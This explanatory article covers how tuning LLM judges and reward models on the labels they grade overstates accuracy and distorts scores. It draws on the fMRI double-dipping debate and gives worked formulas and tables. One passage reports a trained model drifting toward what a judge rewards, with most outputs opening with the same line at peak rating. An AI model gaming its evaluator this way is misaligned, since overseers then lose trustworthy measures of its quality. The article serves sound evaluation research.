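# Risks of tuning an automated evaluator on the data it grades

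## What automated evaluators are and how they are tuned

An automated evaluator is a model that scores or ranks the outputs of other AI systems. Developers use evaluators to compare chatbots, check products before release and supply the training signal for new models, mostly because human grading is slow and expensive. They usually fit the evaluator to human labels first. The labels usually come from the kind of material the evaluator will later grade, because an evaluator tends to be most accurate on familiar material. But this practice can also make an evaluator look more accurate than it is, or inflate the scores of the systems it grades, and some of the resulting errors do not show up in any test on the same data.

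Most evaluators are either judges or reward models. A judge is a language model that developers have prompted or fine-tuned to grade outputs or choose between them. Its prompt contains grading instructions, a user's question and one or two answers, and its output is a verdict. A reward model is a model that developers have trained on preference data, meaning pairs of answers in which a person has marked one as better. It gives a number to an output, usually so that developers can train another model to raise that number. In the most common design, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the gap between two scores stands for a probability:

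P(answer A beats answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that leads by 2 has about an 88% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the weights to make the human choices in the data as probable as possible under this formula. The two types overlap, because developers also train models against judges' verdicts.

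Suppose a retailer runs four customer-service chatbots. Its evaluation team puts the same 200 customer questions to each, and staff label all 800 answers good or bad. The team wants a judge that reproduces those labels, so it can grade the next hundred thousand answers without the staff. The chatbots are the graded systems. Tuning means any choice about the judge that the team makes by looking at labels, even rewording one sentence in the prompt. The team tunes the judge on the 600 answers to 150 of the questions (the tuning set) and measures it on the other 200 answers (the held-out set). If the team later labels more answers to estimate the judge's error rates and correct its scores, those answers would form a calibration set.

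In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) tuned judges for e-commerce chatbots on 9,615 replies, each rated by three annotators, and tested them on 1,941 others. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tuned a judge's prompt on 540 labels, held back 108, and then chose among several judge models, taking into account their agreement with people.

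### Measuring a judge against people

Say the retailer's judge gives these verdicts on the 200 held-out answers:

| | Staff label: good | Staff label: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 135 | 20 | 155 |
| Judge fails | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Agreement is the share of answers on which judge and staff give the same verdict: 165 of 200, or 82.5%. That is only 7.5 percentage points more than a judge would reach by passing every answer. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. Two graders who gave verdicts at random, at the rates in the table, would agree on 63.75% of answers (0.75 × 0.775 + 0.25 × 0.225). Kappa is the judge's improvement over that rate as a share of the largest possible improvement: (0.825 − 0.6375) / (1 − 0.6375), or 0.52. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, 135 of 150, or 90%. Specificity is the share of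 bad answers that it fails, 30 of 50, or 60%. The low specificity shows that this judge is lenient, which agreement and kappa do not reveal.

People do not agree perfectly with each other either, so the natural comparison for a judge's agreement with people is how often people agree among themselves. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable AI behaviour, had six annotators check its judge on 90 items. The judge agreed with annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), while pairs of annotators agreed 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). The agreement expected by chance also depends on the format. In *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025), judges compared two chatbot answers and could pick either one or call a tie. The best judge agreed with people 49% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing and 42% for always picking the longer answer.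 Length here is a cue, meaning a surface feature that predicts the label but is not what the label should record.

The choice of measure can determine which judge a team chooses. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compared two judges on 1,000 model responses, of which 8.3% broke a safety rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while the other caught 57% and cleared 92%. Plain accuracy favours the second judge, 90% to 85%, because nearly all the responses were harmless, but the average of the two rates favours the first, 81% to 75%. Kappa also depends on the share of good answers. If 90% of the retailer's held-out answers had been good and the judge had kept the same sensitivity and specificity, agreement would have risen to 87% and kappa fallen to 0.41.

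### What a team can tune

A team can tune anything that affects the verdicts. If the judge gives marks from 0 to 10, the team has to decide which marks count as a pass. Collot and colleagues advise choosing the threshold that maximizes Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. They recommend choosing it on a separate set of labels from the one used to measure the judge, because a threshold can overfit too.

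Teams can change the prompt in more ways. Many read the judge's mistakes and reword its instructions by hand, but software can also do this. In one method that Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues tested in *PromptOps* (2026), a strong language model reads a batch of labelled items and writes twelve new scoring rubrics. The program then tests these and the existing rubric on a shared batch of labelled items and keeps the best one. Teams can also put labelled examples in the prompt. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle private information, gave judges human annotations for the same prompt they were grading, and the judges' verdicts moved closer to the researchers' own labels.

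Developers also choose the underlying model and its settings. Salinas and colleagues searched 4,480 combinations of 80 prompts, seven models, four levels of randomness in the output, and whether to show the two answers in one order or in both. They tested all the combinations on 400 human-labelled comparisons, the best 1,200 on 1,200 comparisons, and the best 400 on 3,548. They then tested only the winners on 3,000 comparisons that had played no part in the selection. *JudgeArena* (2026), a software framework for running judges, uses the design from that search as its default. Its users therefore rely on choices made with someone else's labels, which matters if they test the judge on the same comparisons.

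Developers can also tune an evaluator by training either a soft prompt or the language model itself. A soft prompt is a short run of numerical vectors that the software places before the ordinary text. Training a soft prompt adjusts these vectors and leaves the language model unchanged. Janusko and colleagues used 32 vectors per judge, after trying 4, 8, 16 and 32. Fine-tuning changes the model's own weights, and developers also use it to make reward models.

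All of these choices take information from the labels, and some of that information is noise: accidents of which answers happened to be in the sample. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, turned this into a limit. Applied to a judge, it runs as follows. Let n be the number of labels, and let I be the mutual information between the team's choice and the measured results, which captures how far the choice depends on noise. On average, the chosen version's measured agreement differs from its true agreement by at most

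σ × √(2I / n)

where σ describes the spread of a single item's result and is at most 0.5 for a right-or-wrong verdict. If the team fixes the judge before it sees any labels, I is zero and the measurement is right on average. If it takes the best-scoring of m equally good versions, I can be as large as the natural logarithm of m. On the retailer's 600 tuning labels, treated as independent, picking the best of 13 prompts could overstate agreement by up to 4.6 percentage points, and picking the best of 4,480 configurations by up to 8.4.

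Those figures are upper limits, and the real error is smaller when one version is clearly better than the rest, because noise then seldom changes the choice. The error can also be larger than a team expects, because m includes every version the team might have ended up with, even those it never wrote down. Hand-editing a prompt therefore has no obvious m, and for fine-tuning m is so large that the limit is not useful.

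### Three meanings of "the same distribution"

Teams often say they tuned and tested a judge on "the same distribution", which can mean they used the same items. If the retailer tunes on 600 answers and then reports agreement on those 600, it is doing what brain-imaging researchers call circular analysis or double dipping. It uses the same data to choose what to measure and then to measure it, without correcting for the choice.

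More often the phrase means new items with the same kind of questions, the same source models and the same annotators, as in the retailer's held-out set. Even these items can differ in whether their questions appeared in the tuning data. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats a judge's input as a draw from two distributions, one of questions and one of responses. It uses one test set with new responses to the training questions and another with questions the judge had never seen. All the judges lost some accuracy on the unseen questions. The retailer's team should therefore split its labels by question. If it had split the 800 answers at random, the tuning set would have contained another chatbot's answer to the same question for almost every held-out answer.

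The third meaning covers outputs that the evaluator helped to shape. Say the retailer retrains a chatbot to raise the judge's score, or has the judge pick the best of ten drafts. The questions and the chatbot's name stay the same, but the answers now lean towards whatever the judge rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. Good accuracy on the old answers may then be a poor guide to the judge's accuracy on the new ones. In one comparison in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a judge with 79.2% accuracy on a fixed test set was more useful for training than a later checkpoint of the same judge with higher accuracy. In another of the paper's runs, 94% of the trained model's outputs opened with the same line at the point in training where the model was rated highest. The results fit the idea that training moved the outputs away from what the fixed tests covered, though the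 study could not isolate that as the cause.

### Two separate harms

Tuning on the data one grades can overstate the accuracy of the evaluator, and it can overstate the quality of the graded system. Either can happen without the other. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula that connects a judge's errors to the scores it hands out:

pass rate = (true share good × sensitivity) + (true share bad × (1 − specificity))

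The judge in the table has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60%. A chatbot that answers well 40% of the time gets a pass rate of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 60%. One that answers well 90% of the time gets 85%. The weak chatbot's pass rate is 20 points too high and the strong one's is 5 points too low, so a true gap of 50 points shrinks to 25. This happens even though the judge's accuracy of 82.5% is not overstated, since it was measured on held-out answers.

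The reported accuracy can also be inflated while the average score stays about right. The team might report 95% agreement from its tuning set for a judge whose agreement on new answers is 82.5%. The average score changes little if the judge's wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out. They nearly do in the table, where the judge passes 77.5% of the answers and the staff pass 75%. The two harms combine when the team uses the inflated accuracy figure to justify accepting the scores without correction.

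A judge's accuracy can also vary between the systems it grades, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. Fiedler tested one judge on two models' answers to biology questions. Its Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for guessing, was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B, which is too close to 0 to distinguish from guessing. A team that tuned and checked the judge only on Qwen's answers would not have seen that it did much worse on Gemma's.

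### Why teams tune on matched data anyway

A team could avoid much of this by tuning on unrelated material, but it would usually get a worse judge. Salinas and colleagues tested two judges that other groups had fine-tuned, PandaLM-7B and JudgeLM-7B, on a set of public chatbot conversations. The judges agreed with people 38% and 42% of the time, no better than always picking the longer answer. Salinas and colleagues attribute this to the conversations being longer and more complex than the fine-tuning data. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) had already described such judges as task-specific classifiers, overfitted to their training data. Singh and colleagues found that fine-tuned judges also did worse on answers from newer, stronger models.

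In their soft-prompt experiments, Janusko and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. Their tuned toxicity judge, based on Llama 3.1 8B, reached about 0.75 on the e-commerce chats it had trained on but only 0.41 on ToxiGen, a collection of isolated statements. Tuning still improved all four of their models on ToxiGen, where three had scored below zero before tuning, so part of what the judges learned carried over.

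Reward models also work better when they match the training run they are used in. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that training results dropped significantly when the reward model had learned from different prompts than those in the later training run, and dropped even more when it started from a different base model than the language model being trained. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on prompts close to those in the training run was a much better guide than accuracy on a general benchmark to which reward model would train the better language model.

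The exceptions are large enough that a team should test for them before using labels for tuning. On PandaLM's own test set, the 70-billion-parameter PandaLM, fine-tuned on matching data, agreed with people 67% of the time. A smaller judge from the search by Salinas and colleagues reached 78% without fine-tuning. Clearer instructions can also achieve much of what tuning does. When Janusko and colleagues replaced a short toxicity rubric with the full guideline the human annotators had followed, the untuned Qwen 3.5 9B's alpha rose from −0.40 to 0.76, though the same change gave mixed results for bias and personalization.

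## The double-dipping dispute in brain imaging

Brain-imaging researchers argued publicly about circular analysis, or double dipping, in 2009. Both sides soon agreed that the practice inflates results, but they disagreed about how much published work this undermined. Much of that disagreement concerned the difference between showing that an effect exists and measuring its size.

### How a search produces a correlation

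The disputed studies used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. An fMRI image usually consists of 40,000 to 500,000 small cubes called voxels. In a typical study, volunteers do two tasks in the scanner, such as listening to angry speech and to neutral speech. For each person, the researchers calculate how much the activity in each voxel differs between the tasks. They also give everyone a questionnaire, for example on anxiety. Then, for each voxel, they calculate the correlation across people between the activity difference and the questionnaire score. They keep the voxels where the correlation passes a threshold and report the correlation for either the average activity of those voxels or the single voxel with the strongest correlation.

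Suppose researchers scan 16 people and test 10,000 brain locations for a correlation between activity and anxiety, and the true correlation is zero at every one. They keep a location if its p-value is below 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation that large less than once in a thousand tries. With 16 people, that takes a correlation above about 0.74 or below about -0.74. If the locations vary independently, about ten will pass (10,000 × 0.001). Their correlations will average about 0.78 in size, and the largest will usually be about 0.83. If the researchers scanned another 16 people, the correlations at the same ten locations would scatter around zero.

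Averaging the chosen locations makes the problem worse. About five of the ten will have positive correlations. The activity at each of these is all noise, some of which happens to follow the anxiety scores. Averaging the five cancels much of the rest, so the averaged activity would correlate with anxiety at about 0.94.

With more people, about ten locations would still pass, but their correlations would be smaller. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing a manuscript*, simulated pairs of unrelated variables. The correlations that reached significance by chance were roughly 0.5 to 0.75 in size with samples of 15, and 0.2 to 0.25 with samples of 100.

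### What the two critiques found

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, began with published correlations that looked too high to be possible. Measurement error weakens the correlation between any two measures:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Reliability means how closely repeated measurements agree. Vul and colleagues used generous reliability estimates of 0.8 for personality questionnaires and 0.7 for fMRI. With those values, even a perfect relationship should produce an observed correlation of just under 0.75 on average, and they used 0.74 as the ceiling. (The threshold in the example above is the same by coincidence.) They collected 55 articles with 274 significant correlations, many of which were above the ceiling. One article reported a correlation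 of 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and a brain region's response to angry speech.

The articles rarely explained how the researchers had chosen their voxels, so Vul and colleagues emailed them and got answers for 53 of the 55 articles. In 28 of those, or 53%, the researchers had picked voxels by their correlation with the behavioural measure and then reported the correlation from the same data. Those studies produced most of the implausible figures, 66 of the 78 correlations above 0.74, according to Vul and colleagues' *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies of emotion”* (2009). To show that the fault was not specific to brain data, Vul and colleagues also searched 3,315 stocks for ones that correlated with the temperature on an Alaskan island over ten trading days. The stocks they selected had an average correlation of −0.87.

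Selection can also create a difference between groups. In one study of jealousy, activity at a location in the brain's insula correlated with self-rated jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. The researchers had chosen that location because its activity correlated with jealousy in men, so selection inflated only the men's figure. Vul and colleagues point out that random data could have produced the same contrast.

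Vul and colleagues recommended that researchers choose voxels without looking at the questionnaire scores, for example by anatomy or by response to the task. Alternatively, researchers could divide each person's scanning runs in half, using one half to choose voxels and the other to measure the correlation. Most laboratories had kept their data, so Vul and colleagues urged them to redo the analyses and publish corrected figures.

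In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) examined all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. In 57 (42%), the researchers had at least once selected data and then analysed the same data in a way that the selection could bias. Another 20 (14%) gave too little information to tell. The 42% isn't comparable with the 53% in the other survey, which covered only papers reporting a type of result prone to the problem. Kriegeskorte and colleagues also counted a paper even if its main claim didn't depend on the faulty analysis, and they did not think all 57 papers were wrong.

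One of their demonstrations shows that splitting the data gives no protection if the split comes too late. They used all the data from an experiment to select voxels that responded differently under different conditions. They then trained a simple classifier on the odd-numbered scanning runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified which task a person was doing more than 90% of the time, and it did about as well when they replaced the brain data with random numbers. When they selected the voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to 50%, the rate for guessing. On the real data, the original analysis had made the effects of the task and of the kind of object the person was looking at seem equally strong. With the new selection, accuracy fell to the guessing rate for the task and to about 75% for the kind of object, which was still significant.

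Kriegeskorte and colleagues advised researchers to report results for the whole brain where they could. Where they had to select, they should show that the selection could not affect the result or use independent data for the final analysis. Cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn, also works if researchers repeat the selection each time.

The same reasoning applies to fitted models, because giving some measurements more weight than others is a gradual form of selection. A linear classifier with 100 inputs can generally separate 100 data points perfectly, even when the labels are meaningless. Statisticians already knew the problem under other names. In *Discussion of “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion”*, Lazar (2009) identified it as selection bias and said it was neither new nor unique to fMRI. In *The Failure of Blobology*, Hanson (2022) complains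 that "double dipping" is just a new name for testing a model on its training set.

### Showing that an effect exists and measuring its size

Several researchers replied that the critics had misread what the studies claimed. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, argued that a whole-brain search is a valid one-step test of where a correlation exists, and that the published correlations only described the places that passed it. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, called the critique overstated and objected that it cast suspicion on sound methods.

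These replies depend on researchers correcting for the number of tests. The simplest correction sets the p-value threshold for each test by dividing the acceptable chance of any false result by the number of tests. To keep that chance at 5% across 10,000 locations, the researchers in the example would need a p-value below 0.000005. The table shows the effect of this stricter threshold when no location has a true correlation.

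| People scanned | p-value threshold | False locations expected | Smallest correlation that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 0.000005 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 0.05 | 0.44 |

The correction removes nearly all the false locations, so a location that passes is good evidence of some relationship. But it also makes the estimate of the relationship's size worse, because it raises the smallest correlation that the researchers can report. With 16 people, a location with a true correlation of 0.5 can pass only if its measured correlation happens to be at least 0.89.

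In their reply, Vul and colleagues agreed that a properly corrected search can show where correlations differ from zero, but added that researchers sometimes got the correction wrong. In one study of social rejection, the researchers accepted any cluster of ten neighbouring voxels that each passed a loose threshold, and claimed a false-positive rate below one in a million per voxel. When Vul and colleagues simulated this rule on pure noise, it produced a false cluster nearly every time. A sound rule would have required clusters of 41 voxels.

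They also disputed the claim that researchers had treated the correlations as mere description. In a 2005 paper, Lieberman and two co-authors had written that activity in one brain region accounted for 74% of the variation in how accurately people sensed their own bodily signals, compared with 16% for a personality questionnaire. Only the 74% came from voxels chosen because they correlated with that accuracy, so the comparison was unfair to the questionnaire. The passage's argument depends on the size of the effect, which is strong evidence against the descriptive reading.

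Nobody knows how large the inflation was across the published work, because few researchers redid their analyses. Vul and colleagues had heard of only one such attempt when they wrote their reply, by Poldrack and Mumford. When Poldrack and Mumford used some scanning runs to choose the voxels and others to measure the correlation, it fell from about 0.81 to about 0.56. The effect in that case was real, as the defenders said, but it explained 31% of the variation rather than 66%.

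Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but mainly blamed small samples. Suppose researchers define ten regions by anatomy, without searching through voxels, and the true correlation in each region is 0.4. With 20 people and a significance threshold of 0.005, each region has only a 13% chance of passing, and the regions that pass show an average correlation of 0.69. Yarkoni also cites a study of 14 people that found absolute correlations between 0.63 and 0.84, and a follow-up with 53 people that found an absolute correlation of 0.28.

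Small samples increase the inflation, but Yarkoni's example still involves selection, because the average of 0.69 leaves out the regions that failed the test. The example also shows that the recommended remedy, using independent data, gives an unbiased figure only if researchers report that figure whether or not it is impressive.

In *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*, five participants in the debate, including Vul, Nichols and Poldrack, separately answered the same 14 questions and then wrote a joint summary. All five agreed that circular estimates are not useful measures of an effect's size, but they disagreed about whether to print them. Vul saw no good reason to, while Nichols would print them if the researchers labelled them clearly and had established the effect with a valid test. Nichols also thought research budgets were too small to require a second group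 of subjects for every study, so researchers would have to choose between locating an effect and measuring it. Poldrack suggested checking a planned analysis by running it on shuffled outcomes, where it should find no effect.

They also agreed that the kind of independent data researchers need depends on their claim. New scans of the same people are enough for a claim about the people in the study, but a claim about people in general requires scans of new people.

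Independent data can also test whether an effect exists. In *Is political ideology correlated with brain structure?*, researchers searched half of their data for links between political views and the volume of brain areas, correcting for the number of comparisons. They publicly registered their findings before analysing the other half. One of these findings, a negative correlation between social ideology and the volume of the anterior cingulate cortex, did not reappear in the second half.

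### Whether reusing data raises the false-positive rate

Researchers often describe double dipping as a source of false positives. Makin, Tyson-Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, hold that it raises the false-positive rate unless researchers correct for it. Rubin (2024), in *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*, argues that double dipping and similar practices don't usually have this effect. A Type I error is a false positive in the narrow sense of rejecting a true null hypothesis. Rubin ties the error rate to the specific claim being tested. Someone who tests 20 separate hypotheses at a threshold of 0.05 has a 5% error rate for each one, however many others they test. The rate rises when the researcher makes a single claim that any one of several tests could support, reaching 14.3% with three tests. Rubin considers such cases easy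 to spot and correct, and attributes failed replications more to researchers misinterpreting their theories, methods and results.

The example of the 10,000 locations supports part of this argument. For any location that the researchers name in advance, the false-positive rate is 0.1%, no matter how many others they test. For the claim that anxiety correlates with activity somewhere in the brain, the rate is almost 100%, and the correction reduces it to 5%. Researchers can therefore search many locations and still validly claim that a correlation exists somewhere, if they set the threshold for that claim.

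The argument is weaker when researchers run a second test on data they have already selected. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated an experiment with four conditions and a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They located the region by searching for voxels that were more active in A than in D, properly correcting for multiple tests. They then used the same data to test whether the region was more active in A than in B. At a threshold of 0.05, the test gave a false positive in 20 of 100 simulations, four times the intended rate. The search had favoured voxels where noise raised the reading for A, and the correction had not prevented this.

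Rubin does not count misspecification as inflating the error rate, so a defender of Rubin's position could call this a misspecified model, because the second test wrongly treats the voxels as unselected. But under either description, a researcher who runs the test will still reach a false conclusion far more often than the threshold implies. The argument also concerns only error rates, so even someone who accepts it has no reason to trust the size of a correlation at selected voxels.

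### Known facts presented as discoveries

In all these cases, researchers mistake noise for a finding or for part of one. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) describes a different form of circularity, in which the pattern is real but follows from already known facts. Rubinov estimates that this problem has affected more than three thousand studies of brain networks over about a decade.

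To illustrate the problem, Rubinov invents a property called cosmicity, meaning resemblance to the universe. The brain and the universe both contain billions of interacting parts arranged in nested structures, so the brain has high cosmicity. A researcher who compares the brain's cosmicity with that of a simple random network will find a highly significant difference, and might conclude that brain activity resembles the dynamics of galaxies. But the known structure of neural circuits probably already explains the resemblance. Cosmicity looked like a discovery in this test because the random network lacked that structure.

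Rubinov proposes a stronger comparison as a remedy, which he calls a benchmark model. Researchers generate many artificial datasets that share every important known feature of the brain and are otherwise as random as possible. They measure the new property in each dataset and check whether the real brain has more of it. If it doesn't, the property adds nothing to what they knew.

Collecting more brain scans would not solve the problem, because new brains would have as much cosmicity as the old ones. Rubinov's estimate of three thousand studies is harder to verify than the counts from 2009, which depended on whether researchers had used the same data twice. Readers can check that from the researchers' methods. Rubinov's estimate depends on what a field already knew and whether that knowledge explains the new result, and specialists can disagree about both.

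### What carries over to evaluators

Choosing a judge's prompt by its agreement with human labels is the same kind of selection as choosing a voxel by its correlation with anxiety, and it inflates the chosen prompt's score for the same reason. The inflation is usually much smaller than in the imaging studies, because a team may compare a few dozen prompts on hundreds of labels, whereas the imaging researchers compared thousands of voxels across a dozen or so people. Most of the prompts will also work to some degree, while most voxels may have no relationship with the behaviour. Fine-tuning is closer to the imaging case because it adjusts a very large number of weights to fit the labels.

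The difference between whether an effect exists and how large it is also matters for the judge of the retailer's chatbots. The tuning set can support the claim that the judge does better than chance, if the team corrects for the number of versions it tried. But the team needs to know how accurate the judge is, because the judge's error rates affect every chatbot's pass rate. Imaging researchers could defend a study by saying that it claimed only that an effect existed. A team that publishes a judge's accuracy can't use that defence, because it has made a claim about size.

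Independent labels remove the inflation that comes from selection, provided the team sets them aside before any tuning and reports the result whatever it is. The kind of independence needed also depends on the claim. Labels on new answers to the 150 tuning questions can show how well the judge handles those questions, but not how well it will handle others, just as new scans of the same people cannot show whether a finding holds for other people.

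Independent labels do not remove the kind of fault that Rubinov describes. Suppose the retailer's staff tend to mark longer answers as good. A judge that has learned only to reward length will do well on the tuning set, and about equally well on new labels from the same staff. Comparing the judge with a benchmark, such as always picking the longer answer, can reveal this. The best judge in the search by Salinas and colleagues, for example, beat this benchmark by much less than it beat random guessing.

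## Measuring an evaluator on the labels used to tune it

If the retailer's team tests many versions of its judge on the same labelled answers and reports the best version's agreement with the labels, that figure will usually be too high. Russo and Zou's formula gives an upper bound on this error. Its typical size depends on ordinary sampling error.

### Keeping the best of many versions

Suppose the versions of an evaluator are all equally good, each agreeing with staff on 75% of answers in the long run. On a random sample of n answers, a version's measured agreement has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / n). With 100 answers that is 4.3 percentage points, so about two-thirds of them will score between 71% and 79%.

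If the team keeps the highest of K scores, and the errors are independent and roughly normal, that score exceeds the judge's true agreement rate by an average of c(K) standard errors, where c(K) is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. c(K) is 0.56 for 2 versions, 1.54 for 10, 2.25 for 50 and 3.04 for 500. With 100 labels, the standard error is 4.3 points, so keeping the best of 50 versions overstates agreement by an average of 2.25 × 4.3, or 9.7 points. The team would report nearly 85% agreement for a judge that will agree with staff on 75% of new answers.

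Real versions of a judge are rarely independent, because rewording a prompt leaves most verdicts unchanged. If the sample happens to contain easy answers, every version's score rises, and this shared luck doesn't help any version win. Only the luck that differs between versions matters. If the errors of any two versions have a correlation of r, the expected overstatement is

c(K) × √(p(1 − p) / n) × √(1 − r)

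where p is the true agreement. At a correlation of 0.8, the best of 50 versions on 100 labels looks 4.4 points too good instead of 9.7. The team can estimate the correlation by counting the answers that one version gets right and another gets wrong. For judges that are right 75% of the time, a correlation of 0.8 means that two versions differ in this way on 7.5% of answers, compared with 37.5% for unrelated versions.

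| Versions tried | Labels | Overstatement, unrelated errors | Overstatement, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 6.7 points | 3.0 points |
| 50 | 100 | 9.7 points | 4.4 points |
| 50 | 400 | 4.9 points | 2.2 points |
| 50 | 1,600 | 2.4 points | 1.1 points |

Halving the overstatement takes four times as many labels. The number of versions matters less, since going from 50 to 500 increases the overstatement by only about a third. For 13 prompts on the retailer's 600 tuning labels, the formula gives an overstatement of 2.9 points if the prompts' errors are unrelated and 1.3 points if their correlation is 0.8, compared with the upper limit of 4.6 points.

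Automatic tools often choose between prompts on much smaller batches. In Kleinkop and colleagues' experiments, the program picked the best of 13 scoring rubrics at its second update using, by default, at most 20 labelled conversation turns. If verdicts were simply right or wrong and every rubric were 75% accurate, the best of 13 on 20 labels would score, on average, 16 percentage points above its true accuracy if the rubrics' errors were unrelated, and 7 points above if their errors had a correlation of 0.8. Kleinkop and colleagues measured error on a five-point scale, so these figures are only a rough guide to the size of the problem. A batch that small can help a program choose a prompt, but the chosen prompt's score on it is a poor estimate of its accuracy.

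Versions usually differ in quality, in which case part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula for the part that comes from luck. On average, luck's share of the winner's lead over the average version is e² / (s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the versions' true accuracies and e is the standard deviation of the luck that differs between them. With 100 labels and a correlation of 0.8, e is 1.9 points. If s is 2 points, the best of 50 versions will lead the average version by about 6.3 points, roughly half of it luck. Tuning has then improved the judge by about 3 points and made its reported accuracy about 3 points too high.

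### How large the overstatement is in practice

Most of the measurements come from prompts that tell a model how to do a task, but judge prompts are selected the same way. Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions by type, classifying banking queries and solving school mathematics problems. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. They then compared the gain on the selection items with the gain on 600 held-out items.

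The cleanest comparison uses rewrites that the program accepted in the first round, before it had used the selection items for anything else. The measured gain was too high by an average of 9.1 points with 16 selection items, 3.2 points with 64 and 0.1 points with 256. Hu and Tang's model, which also accounts for the program keeping only rewrites that appear to be improvements, predicted 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3. The match holds only on average. For the banking queries with 16 items, the model predicted an overestimate of 7.0 points, but the actual overestimate was 12.9.

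*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) offers another check. GEPA, a program that revises prompts after reading their failures, compared nine prompts on 100 questions. The standard error of the difference between two prompts was 1.8 points. By an empirical estimate, chance alone would typically give the best prompt a lead of 2.6 points. Multiplying the standard error by the exact value of c(9), 1.49, gives 2.7. The paper's own approximation is 3.8 points, which matches a common shortcut that replaces c(K) with √(2 ln K). Hu and Tang warn that this shortcut is accurate only for large K.

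The loss is modest in less extreme conditions. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) examined 17 tuning runs that ended with an edited prompt. Accuracy rose by 7.9 points on the questions used for tuning and by 5.2 points on test questions, so about a third of the apparent gain did not carry over. In three runs the tuning score rose while the test score fell, each time by a single question.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for eleven open models on mathematics and law questions. In one analysis, they picked the best prompt and scored it on the same questions. In another, they picked the prompt using half of the questions and scored it on the other half, repeating this over ten random splits. The first method gave scores 0.7 to 0.9 points higher on average. This difference slightly overstates the inflation, because choosing with half the questions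 sometimes yields a worse prompt.

A team with no labels to spare can instead adjust the winning version's score. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) shows how to compute a valid confidence interval for the best of several candidates, however their errors are correlated. The method requires the results of the rejected versions, which people who edit prompts by hand often don't keep.

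### A judge whose agreement fell on new labels

Kochelka and colleagues tested the same tuned prompt on its tuning labels and on held-out labels. They were studying whether language models make more mistakes when their input contradicts what they learned in training. Nine models wrote sentences from structured facts about Czech and Slovak topics. Some of the facts were true, some had names or dates swapped, and some involved invented people and places. A judge then rated each sentence from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the facts it came from.

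The researchers rated 540 sentences and repeatedly revised the judge's prompt to bring DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview's verdicts closer to their own ratings. They then ran the final prompt with five judges on those 540 sentences and on 108 others not used in the revisions. Two of the judges were GPT-5.6 Sol, one with high reasoning effort and one with low. Weighted kappa is a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily, counting a four-point gap 16 times as much as a one-point gap.

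| Judge | Weighted kappa, tuning | Weighted kappa, held out | Exact agreement, tuning | Exact agreement, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 | 67.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 0.744 | 0.739 | 66.7% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (low) | 0.700 | 0.750 | 65.4% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 54.8% | 48.1% |

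Kochelka and colleagues took DeepSeek's drop as a sign of overfitting. The other judges' results support this. Their exact agreement rose by 3 to 6 points on the held-out sentences, which is within sampling error but suggests that the new sentences were not harder to grade.

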